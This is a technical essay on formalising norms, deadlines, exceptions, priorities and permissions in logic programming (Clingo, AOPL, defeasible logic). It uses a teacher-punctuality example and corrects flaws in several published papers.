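The first three rules are recursive. They break a compound constraint into its parts until only comparisons of numbers remain, and the program needs a rule like the last two for each kind of comparison that its norms use. The recursion suits Prolog, which starts from one constraint and works backwards. Clingo tries to build every instance of a rule in advance, so it would keep generating longer `and` terms forever. For Clingo, the rules need an extra condition that limits them to constraints occurring in some norm.

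The paper introduces a function `not` for constraints but gives no rule for satisfying it, so no agent could fulfil an obligation with a negated constraint. The function is unnecessary because each comparison has an opposite. For example, an action that fails `le` satisfies `gt`. The paper's constraint for "overlaps", `and(lt(b, b), lt(e, e))`, is also too weak, so a meeting from 9:00 to 9:30 would count as overlapping a class from 10:00 to 11:00. Adding `gt(e, b)` corrects this.

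### The teacher who comes early

The condition `ge(e, b)` sets a lower limit on the arrival time. If Ada walks in at 9:55, she violates the norm because her arrival ends at minute 595, before the class begins at minute 600.

Deleting it stops the program from wrongly reporting Ada, but lets an old arrival in room 4 count, because `arrive(V)` does not name the class. A compromise is to open the window earlier, for example with `ge(e, tdisp(b, -30))`, which accepts arrivals from 9:30 onwards. The university would have to choose the 30 minutes, and the program would still make mistakes. If Ada also teaches in room 4 from 9:00 to 10:00, she has been there since 8:55 and does not arrive again, so the program would wrongly report a violation.

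The better repair is to change the action. What the university wants is a teacher in the room, so the head can require a stay in the room instead of an arrival:

```
normpos(A, obl(be_in(V)), S,
        and(le(b, tdisp(b, 10)), ge(e, b)), ob101) :-
    fully(occurring(E), S), event_type(E, class),
    holds(venue(E, V), S), holds(role(A, teacher), S).
```

Only one letter of the constraint has changed. The stay has to begin by minute 610 and end no earlier than minute 600.

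| Ada's movements | Correct result | Paper's constraint | No lower limit | Window from 9:30 | Stay in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In at 9:55, stays | Complied | Violated | Complied | Complied | Complied |
| In at 10:14, stays | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| In at 9:40, out at 9:45, never returns | Violated | Violated | Complied | Complied | Violated |
| In since 8:55 for an earlier class | Complied | Violated | Complied | Violated | Complied |

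The repair requires the log to contain exits as well as entries. With a card reader that records only entries, the window is probably the best one can do.

*A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) avoids the problem in another way. Its norms require an agent to bring about a state, and do not apply if that state already holds when the trigger occurs. A teacher who is already in the room at 10:00 acquires no obligation, so cannot violate the norm.

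Two other constraints in the 2018 paper err in the opposite direction. The tax norm, which requires payment within the first 31 days of the year, has no lower limit, so somebody who paid once in 2015 has complied for every later year. Akinkunmi and Babalola find the same fault in the notation of King and colleagues. The norm about late arrivals at examinations has no upper limit, so a student who sits examinations in the same hall on Monday and Tuesday violates Monday's norm, because Tuesday's arrival is more than 30 minutes after Monday's examination began. The norm needs a second part, `le(e, e)`, so that only arrivals before the end of the examination count.

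A constraint can also place the action before the trigger. In the 2021 paper's examples, a robot car must notify a garage at least 24 hours before it arrives for servicing, and a patient must fast for 12 hours before a blood test. If somebody enters the situation only when the patient turns up, the program derives the obligation too late for the patient to obey it. For the program to guide the patient as well as check compliance, somebody must enter the appointment in advance as a planned situation with a future time. Ada's timetable lists her classes in this way.

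### A norm repealed during the class

Only a norm that is in force can bind anyone, and a single rule can check this for every named norm. In Akinkunmi and Babalola's rule, a norm is valid for a situation if it was enacted no later than the start of the situation and was not repealed between its enactment and the end of the situation.

Suppose Ada arrives at 10:14 and the university repeals `ob101` at 10:30. Her class ends at 11:00, so the repeal falls within the situation and the norm is not valid for that situation. A check at 10:20 reports a violation, but a check at 10:40 does not. If the university had waited until 11:01, checks would have kept reporting the violation. The effect is worse with long situations. The tax norm's situation lasts the whole calendar year, so a repeal in December cancels the violations of everyone who failed to pay in January. The paper's introduction suggests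 a better test, which is whether the norm was valid when the violation took place.

Statute law usually treats the matter in that way. Under section 16 of the United Kingdom's *Interpretation Act 1978*, the repeal of an Act does not affect obligations or liabilities that people have already incurred, unless the contrary intention appears. The Irish Statute Book has a similar provision, under which penalties for earlier contraventions survive a repeal. A university handbook is not an Act, but the same default makes sense for it. The program then has to compare the repeal with the deadline:

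```
due(ob101, S, G + 10) :- normpos(_, _, S, _, ob101), begin(S, G).
lapsed(N, S) :- repealed(N, R), due(N, S, D), R <= D.
valid(N, S) :- enacted(N, T), begin(S, G), T <= G,
               not annulled(N), not lapsed(N, S).
```

A repeal at 10:30 leaves Ada's violation in place, because the deadline passed at 10:10. A repeal at 10:05 ends the norm before anyone can break it. These rules assume that the university enacts each norm only once.

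The condition `not annulled(N)` is needed because some repeals are retroactive. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo) distinguishes abrogation, which usually leaves a norm's earlier effects alone, from annulment, which removes the norm and all the effects it ever had. If a court annuls `ob101`, Ada's violation must be removed, along with any fine that followed from it. A program that derives everything afresh from the log does this automatically, because one of the conditions for the fine no longer holds. It is harder for a system that stores each conclusion as it goes. *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues) gives the example of a rule that produces b and another that produces c from b. Blocking b from the date of the annulment leaves c in place, and removing all the conclusions that follow from b can take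 a lot of computation when the chain of rules is long.

They also distinguish the time an event happened from the time at which somebody asks about it. If a court nullifies a 2001 law in 2005, the law was never in force from the standpoint of 2007, but it was in force from the standpoint of 2001. An auditor who wants to know whether the checker was right to accuse Ada at 10:20 needs an answer based on how things stood when the accusation was made. `annulled` and `valid` would both need another argument for a date to support this.

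The requirement that a norm be enacted no later than the start of the situation it governs also causes a problem. It reasonably exempts a 10:00 class from a punctuality rule enacted at 10:05. But the paper also encodes a ban on releasing confidential documents, where the situation is the whole period during which a document is confidential. If the university classifies a document in March and enacts the ban in April, the ban never covers that document.

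### The alarm that keeps ringing

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk consider a norm that everyone must leave the building within 10 minutes if the alarm rings. The alarm starts at 10:00 and rings until 10:20. A programmer might write:

```
ringing(600..620).
leave_by(T + 10) :- ringing(T).
```

The first line stands for 21 facts, one for each minute, and the rule derives 21 deadlines, from 10:10 to 10:30. If only the latest one counts, then for as long as the alarm rings the deadline stays 10 minutes away, and a person who strolls out at 10:30 has complied. If all of them count, a person who leaves at 10:15 has missed five deadlines and broken one norm five times. The rule should count from the moment the ringing starts:

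```
start(T) :- ringing(T), not ringing(T - 1).
leave_by(T + 10) :- start(T).
```

Now there is one deadline, 10:10. Akinkunmi and Babalola's formalism gives the same result if the alarm is a single event with a single situation from 600 to 620 and the constraint refers to its beginning. Writing `tdisp(e, 10)` by mistake moves the deadline to 10:30, and there is no deadline until the alarm stops. The formalism also requires somebody to turn the sensor's readings into one event. If the sensor misses a reading at 10:05, the program records a second alarm at 10:06. If the constraint accepts only departures after the alarm starts, a person who left at 10:04 would then have to go back in and leave again. In Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's model, the norm does not apply to people who are already outside.

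A moving deadline can also be correct. In their other example, somebody announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within 10 minutes, and repeats the announcement 2 minutes later. Arguably the deadline is then 10:12. Two announcements make two situations, hence two tokens, so a person who leaves at 10:11 breaks one and satisfies the other. To get a single deadline, the later announcement has to cancel the earlier one:

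```
announced(a1, 600).   announced(a2, 602).
cancelled(A) :- announced(A, T), announced(A2, T2), T < T2, T2 <= T + 10.
leave_by(T + 10) :- announced(A, T), not cancelled(A).
```

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk handle both examples with two relations between norms. A norm can block later applications of itself or of another norm, as with the alarm, or cancel earlier ones, as with the loudspeaker. The programmer has to specify which relation each norm has, because the wording "leave within 10 minutes" fits either. If a caretaker repeated the announcement every 9 minutes, the deadline would keep moving and nobody could miss it, so Hindriks and van Riemsdijk forbid infinite chains of shifts. This restriction does little in practice, because every real log is finite and even a chain of a thousand shifts satisfies it. A limit on the number of extensions, or a final time that no announcement can move,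 would work better.

None of this specifies what happens after the deadline. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, contrast an invoice, which the customer still has to pay after the due date, with a wedding cake, which nobody wants after the wedding. They classify deadlines by four yes-or-no questions, including whether the obligation persists after the deadline, and find that 9 of the 16 combinations of answers make sense. The head of `ob101` has no part that records whether the obligation persists. At 10:12 Ada should presumably still hurry to room 4, but her norm token doesn't require it. The university can write a separate norm for teachers who are already late, or the programmer can add a sixth part to the head.

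### Can an implication have a name?

Akinkunmi and Babalola aim their claim that an implication cannot identify its norm at Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor, among others, who published a notation of timed "if ... then" rules in 2005. Two years later, however, Governatori was using the same style of rule with names. In the 2007 paper on deadlines, every rule has a unique label, and a violation carries the name of the group of rules that produced it. Put in the notation used here, their rule for unpaid invoices comes to this:

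```
viol(inv, T + 31) :- got_invoice(T), obl(pay, T + 31).
```

Other rules in the group create the obligation to pay and end it once the customer has paid. A customer who receives an invoice on day 0 and pays on day 20 has no obligation left on day 31, so the program derives no violation.

The complaint still holds in part, because the conclusion `viol(inv, 31)` identifies the norm and the day but not the invoice. A customer with two invoices has only one obligation, `pay`, and a single payment ends it. This is easy to correct by giving `pay` and `viol` an argument for the invoice number, and the result is still an implication. Abrahams and Bacon had named both the norm and its occasion in 2002, so Akinkunmi and Babalola overstate the novelty of their kind of violation inference. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) traces the practice of labelling violations with a number for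 the norm to even earlier work in a different family of logics.

A label in a head is also only a convention, so a programmer could write `ob101` in the head of a rule about parking. Akinkunmi and Babalola want every rule to have its own identifier, which causes difficulties when one norm needs several rules. If the punctuality norm also covers laboratory sessions, it needs a second rule. A teacher who is late for both a lecture and a laboratory session has then broken one norm twice, but with separate identifiers the report would show two different norms. Governatori and colleagues avoid this by naming the group of rules.

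The five-part head puts the agent, the occasion, the time limit and the name into one conclusion, so a programmer needs to write the validity check, and the violation-detection rules that follow from it, only once for all norms.

### Back to clock times

Akinkunmi and Babalola concede one advantage to low-level norms, which is that contradictions between them are easier to find. Suppose a caretaker forbids anyone to enter room 4 between 9:55 and 10:12 because the floor is wet. In a program, this prohibition has its own situation, the wet floor, and its own constraint relative to that situation. Comparing it with `ob101` term by term reveals nothing, because `tdisp(b, 10)` means 10 minutes after the start of the class in one norm and 10 minutes after the start of the mopping in the other. The program first has to convert both into clock times. Akinkunmi and Babalola say that such a conversion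 is necessary but do not supply one. For `ob101` the conversion takes one line:

```
window(A, Act, G, G + 10, S) :- normpos(A, obl(Act), S, _, ob101), begin(S, G).
```

With the constraint from the 2018 paper, Ada must arrive between 10:00 and 10:10 and may not enter between 9:55 and 10:12, so she cannot avoid breaking one of the norms. With the repaired constraint, she can enter at 9:50 and stay. If the caretaker closes the room at 8:00, no constraint will let her comply with both norms, and somebody has to decide which one takes priority.

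## Writing exceptions and priorities

The simplest way for one rule to override another is to be an exception to it. Suppose that under a rule on leave, a teacher with approved leave need not come to class. On Monday, the logs for Ada's 10:00 class and Ben's class are both empty, but only Ada has approved leave. Ben has violated `ob101` by not coming, but Ada has not, because the norm did not apply to her. Since the logs look the same, a program can only tell the two cases apart using the rules and the record of leave.

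An exception also differs from forgiveness. If the dean waives Ben's fine because his train broke down, Ben has still broken the norm.

### A "not excused" condition

The shortest way to write the exception is an extra condition in the rule that creates the obligation:

```
teacher(ada, c1).   on_leave(ada, c1).
teacher(ben, c2).
obl(T, arrive(C), ob101) :- teacher(T, C), not excused(T, C).
excused(T, C) :- on_leave(T, C).
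viol(T, arrive(C), N) :- obl(T, arrive(C), N), not on_time(T, C).
```

With the earlier definition of `on_time` and an empty log, the program derives an obligation and a violation for Ben, and neither for Ada. A new kind of excuse needs only a new rule, such as `excused(T, C) :- cancelled(C).` An exception can have its own exceptions. For example, if leave does not cover examinations, the body of the leave rule becomes `on_leave(T, C), not exam(C)`.

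The condition `not excused(T, C)` belongs in the rule for the obligation. If it were in the rule for `viol` instead, the program would list the same violations but still conclude that Ada must come to class. A rule that calls for a substitute when nobody has to teach a class would then not apply. The condition for the dean's forgiveness belongs later, in the rule for the fine.

`on_leave` does not record when the leave was approved, so an approval entered on Tuesday would erase Monday's violation. If the university does not want that, the rule needs a condition that the approval came before the class.

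This method works well while one person writes all the rules and each norm has a few exceptions, but it becomes awkward when norms from different authors conflict. In the case of the caretaker's wet floor, either the teaching norm needs a condition about floors or the caretaker's ban needs one about teaching. With forty norms that might conflict, the author of each has to keep track of the other thirty-nine.

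### Labelled defaults

AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, lets authors keep the rules short and state the priorities separately. Gelfond and Lobo designed it in 2008. A rule in AOPL can conclude `permitted(e)`, `-permitted(e)`, `obl(h)` or `-obl(h)`, where `e` is an action and `h` is an action or its omission. The word "normally" marks a default, which is a defeasible rule: its conclusion lapses when an exception or a stronger rule applies. Rules without that word are strict. Here is the policy for Ada and one class:

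```
ob101: normally obl(arrive)  if teaches
lv5:   normally -obl(arrive) if on_leave
prefer(lv5, ob101)
```

The conclusion of `lv5` only frees Ada from the duty, so she may still come. The last line gives the leave rule priority. An author can state preferences only between defaults, because a strict rule always overrides the defaults that conflict with it. In a full policy the labels contain variables, as in `ob101(T, C)`, which gives each pair of teacher and class a separate copy of the rule.

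The original translation into answer set programming turns the three lines into these:

```
obl(arrive)  :- teaches,  not ab(ob101), not -obl(arrive).
-obl(arrive) :- on_leave, not ab(lv5),   not obl(arrive).
ab(ob101)    :- on_leave.
```

`ab` stands for "abnormal". Ada must arrive if she teaches the class, nothing makes `ob101` abnormal in her case, and the program cannot derive the opposite. Her leave makes `ob101` abnormal, so only the second rule applies. In *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, Inclezan (2023) prints the third line with the label of the stronger rule. Here that would give `ab(lv5)`, and leave would switch off the leave rule itself. This must be a slip, because the paper's new translation marks the weaker rule.

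An answer set of the original translation does not show which rule produced `obl(arrive)`. Inclezan's new translation therefore represents each rule as a named object, and *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) extends it to a sequence of time steps.

### The translation rule by rule

The translation first describes the policy as a list of facts:

```
rule(ob101).               rule(lv5).
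type(ob101, defeasible).   type(lv5, defeasible).
head(ob101, obl(arrive)).  head(lv5, neg(obl(arrive))).
mbr(b(ob101), teaches).    mbr(b(lv5), on_leave).
prefer(lv5, ob101).
```

`rule` introduces a label, `type` distinguishes strict rules from defaults, and `head` gives the conclusion. `b(ob101)` is a name for the body of `ob101`, and `mbr`, short for "member", lists one condition in that body. A rule with three conditions has three `mbr` facts. Four more facts describe the situation:

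```
fluent(teaches).  fluent(on_leave).
holds(teaches).   holds(on_leave).
```

The remaining rules are the same for every policy. They appear here without the argument for time and without the parts that deal with negated conditions. Three of them decide whether a body holds:

```
body(R, b(R)) :- rule(R).
-holds(B) :- body(R, B), mbr(B, F), fluent(F), -holds(F).
holds(B)  :- body(R, B), not -holds(B).
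```

A body fails if one of its members is false, and otherwise it holds. The next two rules match each head with its opposite, and a similar pair does the same for `permitted`:

```
opp(R, obl(H))      :- head(R, neg(obl(H))).
opp(R, neg(obl(H))) :- head(R, obl(H)).
```

The last four decide which rules apply:

```
holds(ab(R2)) :- prefer(R1, R2), holds(b(R1)).
holds(R) :- type(R, strict), holds(b(R)).
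holds(R) :- type(R, defeasible), holds(b(R)), opp(R, O),
            not holds(O), not holds(ab(R)).
holds(H) :- holds(R), head(R, H).
```

The bodies of both rules hold for Ada. Because of the preference, `ob101` is abnormal and does not apply. The program cannot derive `obl(arrive)` in any other way, so `lv5` applies. The answer set contains the conclusion, `holds(neg(obl(arrive)))`, and `holds(lv5)`, which identifies the rule responsible for it.

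Two details can cause trouble. The first is missing information. Because a body holds unless one of its members is known to be false, a teacher whose file has no entry about leave counts as being on leave. Tummala and Inclezan avoid this by assuming that every state lists each condition as true or false. Attendance records are rarely so complete, and a program that uses them needs one more line:

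```
-holds(F) :- fluent(F), not holds(F).
```

Inclezan's 2023 version doesn't need the extra line, since it counts the conditions known to be true and requires all of them.

Second, a preference disables the weaker rule even if the heads of the two rules are unrelated. If somebody types `prefer(lv5, lib3)` by mistake, where `lib3` obliges staff to return library books, teachers on leave no longer have to return them.

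Tummala and Inclezan wrote a Python program that generates the facts from the policy. It also replaces comparisons such as "speed greater than the limit plus 5" with terms like `gt(S, S1+5)`, because a solver does not accept a comparison as an argument of `mbr`.

### Strict rules can be broken too

Suppose the university adds a rule without "normally", under which teachers must come to their own examinations:

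```
rule(ex9).  type(ex9, strict).  head(ex9, obl(arrive)).
mbr(b(ex9), exam).  fluent(exam).  holds(exam).
```

Ada is on leave on the day of her examination. `ex9` applies because its body holds, so the program derives `obl(arrive)`. This blocks `lv5`, and Ada must come. If she stays at home, the following rule reports her:

```
action(arrive).
viol(R) :- holds(R), head(R, obl(E)), action(E), not occurs(E).
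```

It contains no condition on the type of the rule, so it works the same way for `ex9` and `ob101`. Tummala and Inclezan, whose version also attaches a penalty for use in planning, stress that "strict" concerns only whether a rule can have exceptions. In their traffic example, the ban on rolling past a stop sign is strict, but a car can still roll past one. The term "strict" can lead people to write such a rule as an integrity constraint by mistake.

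### Two defaults without a preference

Without `prefer(lv5, ob101)`, and leaving the examination aside, `ob101` applies if the program cannot derive that Ada is free of the duty to arrive, and `lv5` applies if it cannot derive that she has the duty. This is the same kind of loop as in the example of the meeting on Monday or Tuesday, and the program again has two answer sets. Ada has the duty in only one of them, so if she is absent, only that one contains a violation.

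Clingo stops at the first answer set unless the user asks for more. If a policy has several, whether Ada's name appears in the report can depend on the solver's search order. Tummala and Inclezan assume that every policy has exactly one answer set, and they think that having several usually results from a design flaw.

Defeasible logic, which Nute developed, treats the same conflict differently. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming*, describe a theory in this logic as having five parts. Facts are beyond dispute, and so are conclusions that follow from facts by strict rules. Defeasible rules support conclusions that contrary evidence can defeat. Defeaters can block a conclusion but never support one. A superiority relation states which rule wins a conflict. For the teacher, with `->` for strict rules, `=>` for defeasible rules and `~>`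 for defeaters, a theory might be:

```
facts: teaches, on_leave
ex9:   exam     -> must_arrive
ob101: teaches  => must_arrive
lv5:   on_leave ~> no_duty
```

Here `lv5` is a defeater. It stops the program from concluding that Ada must arrive, but it does not prove that she has no duty to arrive.

Proving a conclusion defeasibly requires a strict or defeasible rule for it whose conditions are all provable. The opposite conclusion must not follow from facts and strict rules alone. Every rule for the opposite conclusion, including defeaters, must also either have a condition that fails or be inferior to an applicable rule for the original conclusion.

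If `lv5` is an ordinary defeasible rule and the theory states no superiority between rules, defeasible logic concludes neither `must_arrive` nor `no_duty`. The proof of `must_arrive` fails because no rule overrides `lv5`, and the proof of `no_duty` fails because no rule overrides `ob101`.

Antoniou and colleagues show that a short logic program can do this reasoning. Here is a version for rules with one condition each:

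```
definitely(X) :- fact(X).
definitely(X) :- strict(R, X, B), definitely(B).
defeasibly(X) :- definitely(X).
defeasibly(X) :- supports(R, X, B), defeasibly(B), contrary(X, Y),
                 not definitely(Y), not overruled(X).
overruled(X)  :- contrary(X, Y), rule(S, Y, B), defeasibly(B),
                 not defeated(S).
defeated(S)   :- rule(S, Y, _), contrary(X, Y), sup(T, S),
                 supports(T, X, B), defeasibly(B).
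```

`supports` covers strict and defeasible rules, `rule` covers these and defeaters, and `sup(T, S)` means that T is superior to S. In the conflict over Ada's leave, the program derives `overruled(must_arrive)` and `overruled(no_duty)`. Its only answer set includes neither `must_arrive` nor `no_duty` as a conclusion. Superiority matters only between rules with contrary heads, so the mistaken preference about library books would have no effect.

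The treatments give different reports about a teacher who did not come to class:

| Teacher's record | `not excused` | AOPL, 2025 translation | Defeasible logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave refused | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| On leave, leave rule has priority | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| On leave, no priority stated | Cannot arise | Violation in one of two answer sets | No violation |
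| No entry about leave | Violation | No violation, unless the program has the extra line | Violation |

Defeasible logic gives one definite answer, which is convenient but can hide a conflict between rules. If a violation report does not name Ada, the reader cannot tell whether the university excused her or wrote two rules that contradict each other.

The program and defeasible logic do not always give the same conclusions. Antoniou and colleagues prove that a conclusion is defeasibly provable exactly when every answer set contains it, provided that no conclusion depends on itself through a chain of rules. Real handbooks can contain such chains. Suppose that teachers must come to their classes, that a teacher who must come to a certain class counts as overloaded, and that overloaded teachers need not come. The program then derives that the teacher must come if and only if it does not derive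 this, so it has no answer set, and the report on every other teacher is lost too. Defeasible logic leaves this one duty undecided and still gives the other conclusions. To make the program match the logic in all cases, Antoniou and colleagues interpret it under the Kunen semantics, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown.

### Checking a policy for conflicts

It is better to find conflicts between rules before a policy is in use. Inclezan's example has two sentences: an officer may not command a mission that the officer authorised, and a colonel may command a mission that the colonel authorised. Read as strict rules, they contradict each other for any colonel who has authorised a mission. Gelfond and Lobo assumed that both were defaults and gave priority to the one about colonels. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to a programmer, who may know less about the army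 than the policy's author does. In her framework, each rule keeps the sentence it came from, and the program returns the two conflicting sentences to the author.

This works because the new translation still has an answer set when the policy is inconsistent. `permitted(e)` and `neg(permitted(e))` are different terms, so one answer set can contain both, and another rule can detect the pair. Under the original translation, the colonel's case has no answer set.

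A similar check finds conflicting defaults with no preference between them. It looks for two live defaults with opposite heads, where a default is live if its body holds and nothing makes it abnormal:

```
live(R) :- type(R, defeasible), holds(b(R)), not holds(ab(R)).
ambiguous(R1, R2) :- live(R1), head(R1, obl(E)),
                     live(R2), head(R2, neg(obl(E))).
```

Without the preference, `ambiguous(ob101, lv5)` appears in both answer sets, so the reviewer needs to compute only one. The rule can also report an ambiguity that doesn't exist. On the day of the examination, the strict rule determines the conclusion, but the bodies of the two defaults still hold. Inclezan therefore first checks that neither conclusion is in every answer set, then uses a rule like this one to explain why neither is.

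Another check finds actions that the policy does not cover. It distinguishes actions that no rule mentions from actions whose rules do not currently apply, and for the latter it lists the conditions that failed.

The caretaker's wet floor needs a different check. Suppose `fl2` is a default with the head `neg(permitted(arrive))` and the condition that the floor is wet. The opposite of `neg(permitted(arrive))` is `permitted(arrive)`, not `obl(arrive)`, so both `fl2` and `ob101` apply in the same answer set. Ada will break a norm whatever she does. This rule reports the pair:

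```
conflict(R1, R2, 1) :- holds(R1), head(R1, obl(E)),
                       holds(R2), head(R2, neg(permitted(E))).
```

Inclezan labels the most urgent kind of conflict 1. A 2 means that the agent may do an action but must refrain from it, and a 3 means that an action is obligatory but no rule permits or forbids it. A separate check detects `obl(arrive)` together with `obl(neg(arrive))`, since no agent can satisfy both.

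Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, an architecture for software agents that plan under policies, had earlier used integrity constraints to rule out the first two kinds of conflict. With such a constraint, a wet floor in room 4 leaves the whole program without an answer set. Reporting the conflict seems better, because the policy's author can then repair it. Adding `prefer(fl2, ob101)` is enough, because the ban then makes `ob101` abnormal and Ada no longer has to enter. This repair works only because preferences in AOPL apply whether or not the heads conflict, which also caused the trouble with the library books.

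AOPL does not treat "not permitted to do e" and "obliged not to do e" as equivalent. Tummala and Inclezan give two optional rules that derive each from the other. If a policy includes these rules, the wet floor should produce both `obl(arrive)` and `obl(neg(arrive))`.

### Strong and weak permission

If no rule mentions room 4 on Sundays, Ada has a weak permission to enter it then, meaning that the program cannot derive a prohibition. She has a strong permission if a rule grants it, such as a handbook rule that staff may use classrooms at weekends. If the caretaker then bans weekend entry, the weak permission disappears, but the strong one conflicts with the ban, and somebody has to decide which takes priority. AOPL distinguishes the two kinds of permission because `permitted(e)` needs a rule, and a separate test shows whether the program derives `-permitted(e)`.

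Strong permissions often work as exceptions to prohibitions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) cites an Australian credit law that forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. It encodes the law as a general prohibition and a rule that permits licence holders to engage in those activities, and makes the permission superior to the prohibition.

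Writing a permission as an opposite obligation would be a mistake. For example, a norm might forbid U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the sign's rule concludes that drivers must make a U-turn, and is superior to the prohibition, everyone who sees the sign has to turn round. A defeater avoids this because it blocks the prohibition without obliging anyone to do anything. A special kind of rule that concludes only permissions also avoids it.

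Governatori and colleagues argue that the two devices do nearly the same thing, except that a permissive rule can also contain a ranked list. Their example is the right of a US copyright owner to recover either actual damages or statutory damages of $750 to $30,000. The example fits imperfectly, because in their logic the second permission applies when a prohibition blocks the first, whereas the statute lets the owner choose.

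Weak permission looks easier, since it is negation as failure applied to an obligation. It becomes difficult when two obligations conflict. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, writes such a conflict as a pair of rules like the first two below. The other two define weak permission:

```
obl(enter)       :- not obl(neg(enter)).
obl(neg(enter))  :- not obl(enter).
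weak(enter)      :- not obl(neg(enter)).
weak(neg(enter)) :- not obl(enter).
```

There are two answer sets. One contains `obl(enter)` and `weak(enter)`, and the other contains `obl(neg(enter))` and `weak(neg(enter))`. Neither obligation is in both, so by the definition Ada should have both weak permissions. But neither weak permission is in both answer sets, so accepting only what all answer sets share yields neither the obligations nor the weak permissions. In defeasible logic, neither obligation is provable, and Governatori and colleagues accept both weak permissions.

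Whether a conflict between norms yields a weak permission or none can determine if somebody has committed a violation. Governatori bases an example on the Sea Watch 3, a rescue ship that the Italian government banned from rescuing migrants in certain waters in 2019. The ban conflicts with maritime law, which requires a nearby ship to help a vessel in distress. In the example, a ship that is permitted not to help must alert the authorities and keep clear. Suppose the ship alerts them but stays. Staying is a violation if the conflict yields a weak permission not to help, because the ship then had to keep clear, but not if it yields no permission. An Italian tribunal held that maritime law prevailed in the actual case, and giving that rule priority removes the duty to keep clear.

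One might compute the obligations first and add the weak permissions at the end. Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in *Deontic Argumentation*, show with an abstract example why this fails. In terms of the ship, suppose a weaker rule orders it to hold its position. The first pass concludes that the ship must hold its position, since the permission that triggers the stronger duty to keep clear does not exist yet. When the permission arrives, the wrong conclusion is already in place. They propose a new semantics for systems of arguments that supports weak permission in such conflicts. In the program for defeasible logic, one extra rule is enough, as long as the norms contain no loops:

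```
defeasibly(may_refrain) :- not defeasibly(must_help).
```

The program then uses `may_refrain` like any other conclusion, so the duty to keep clear follows and overrides the order to hold position.

### The cost of computing permissions

Governatori and colleagues prove that drawing conclusions in their logic, with both kinds of permission, takes time proportional to the total size of the rules. That size includes every copy of a rule made by replacing its variables with particular individuals, so a rule about any teacher and any class has one copy for each combination of the two. For answer set programs in general, deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete even without variables, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

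Much of this difficulty comes from unresolved conflicts. If 20 teachers are on leave and the policy includes no preference between `ob101` and `lv5`, each teacher doubles the number of answer sets, giving 1,048,576. A program that lists them all before reporting the conclusions they share will take a long time and reach no conclusion about those 20 teachers. The check for ambiguity finds all 20 conflicts in the first answer set.

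## Finding violations in a record of actions

After exceptions and priorities settle which norms apply to Ada on a given morning, the program has to compare those norms with what she did. Akinkunmi and Babalola infer a violation when a norm token binds the agent, the agent fails to do what the token requires, and the norm was valid for the situation.

### The rules and their verdicts

In the notation used so far, with `sat` and `valid` as before, their rules come to this:

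```
done(A, Y, S, C) :- act_type(X, Y), actor(A, X), sat(X, S, C).

conform(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, obl(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                    done(A, Y, S, C).
violate(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, obl(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                    not done(A, Y, S, C).
violate(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, pro(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                    done(A, Y, S, C).
conform(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, pro(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
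                    not done(A, Y, S, C).
```

The relation `done` holds if agent A performed an action X of type Y at a time that satisfies constraint C for situation S. In the paper, an agent violates an obligation if every action was of the wrong type, by another agent, or at the wrong time. A rule body cannot contain "for every", so the program defines `done` for a single action and then negates it. Prohibitions use the same test with the results reversed, so an agent violates a prohibition if `done` holds and conforms to it otherwise. Permissions need no test, because in the paper every agent conforms to every permission.

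Ada's token under `ob101` requires her to arrive in room 4 in situation s1, a class that runs from minute 600 to minute 660. Suppose that she comes at 10:08:

```
act_type(x1, arrive(room4)).   actor(ada, x1).
begin(x1, 608).                end(x1, 608).
```

Her arrival ends no earlier than 600 and no later than 610, so `done` holds and the program derives `conform(ada, ob101, s1)`. If she comes at 10:15, `sat` fails because 615 is later than 610. The log has no other action to try, so `not done` succeeds and the program derives `violate(ada, ob101, s1)`. If she never comes, the log has no entry, and the program derives the same violation.

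A university would probably treat a teacher who came 15 minutes into the class differently from one who stayed at home. One more rule separates the two cases:

```
late(A, N, S, X) :- violate(A, N, S), normpos(A, obl(Y), S, _, N),
                    act_type(X, Y), actor(A, X), end(X, F),
                    begin(S, G), end(S, H), G <= F, F <= H.
```

For the arrival at 10:15, the program now also derives `late(ada, ob101, s1, x1)`, where the last argument identifies the log entry that proves the lateness.

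### Naming the situation instead of the time

Akinkunmi and Babalola deliberately leave the time out of the answer, which contains the agent, the norm and the situation. Under a rule that Stratulat and colleagues published in 2001, an agent violates an obligation at time t if the period for acting ended before t and the agent has not acted. Akinkunmi and Babalola think this is flawed because a time alone does not describe the circumstances of a violation. They compare two descriptions of a violation by a Mr X. In one, he broke the promptness obligation for the CSC777 class of 1 April 2016. In the other, he broke an obligation to report at a lecture theatre between 10:00 and 10:10 that day.

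The report that mentions the class is more useful because Mr X can look up the norm and the class, whereas the other report would fit equally well if he had only promised to meet a colleague there. But a program can report both the situation and the time, and an enforcer sometimes needs the time, for example to check whether the norm was in force when the agent broke it. The rule they reject also requires the period for acting to be over, unlike theirs.

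### Misprints in the published rules

The five rules above correct some slips in the paper. In the printed rule for violating an obligation, the token contains the variable `act-type`, but the test on the log uses `a-type`. The equivalent slip here would be:

```
violate(A, N, S) :- normpos(A, obl(Y), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
                    not done(A, Z, S, C).
```

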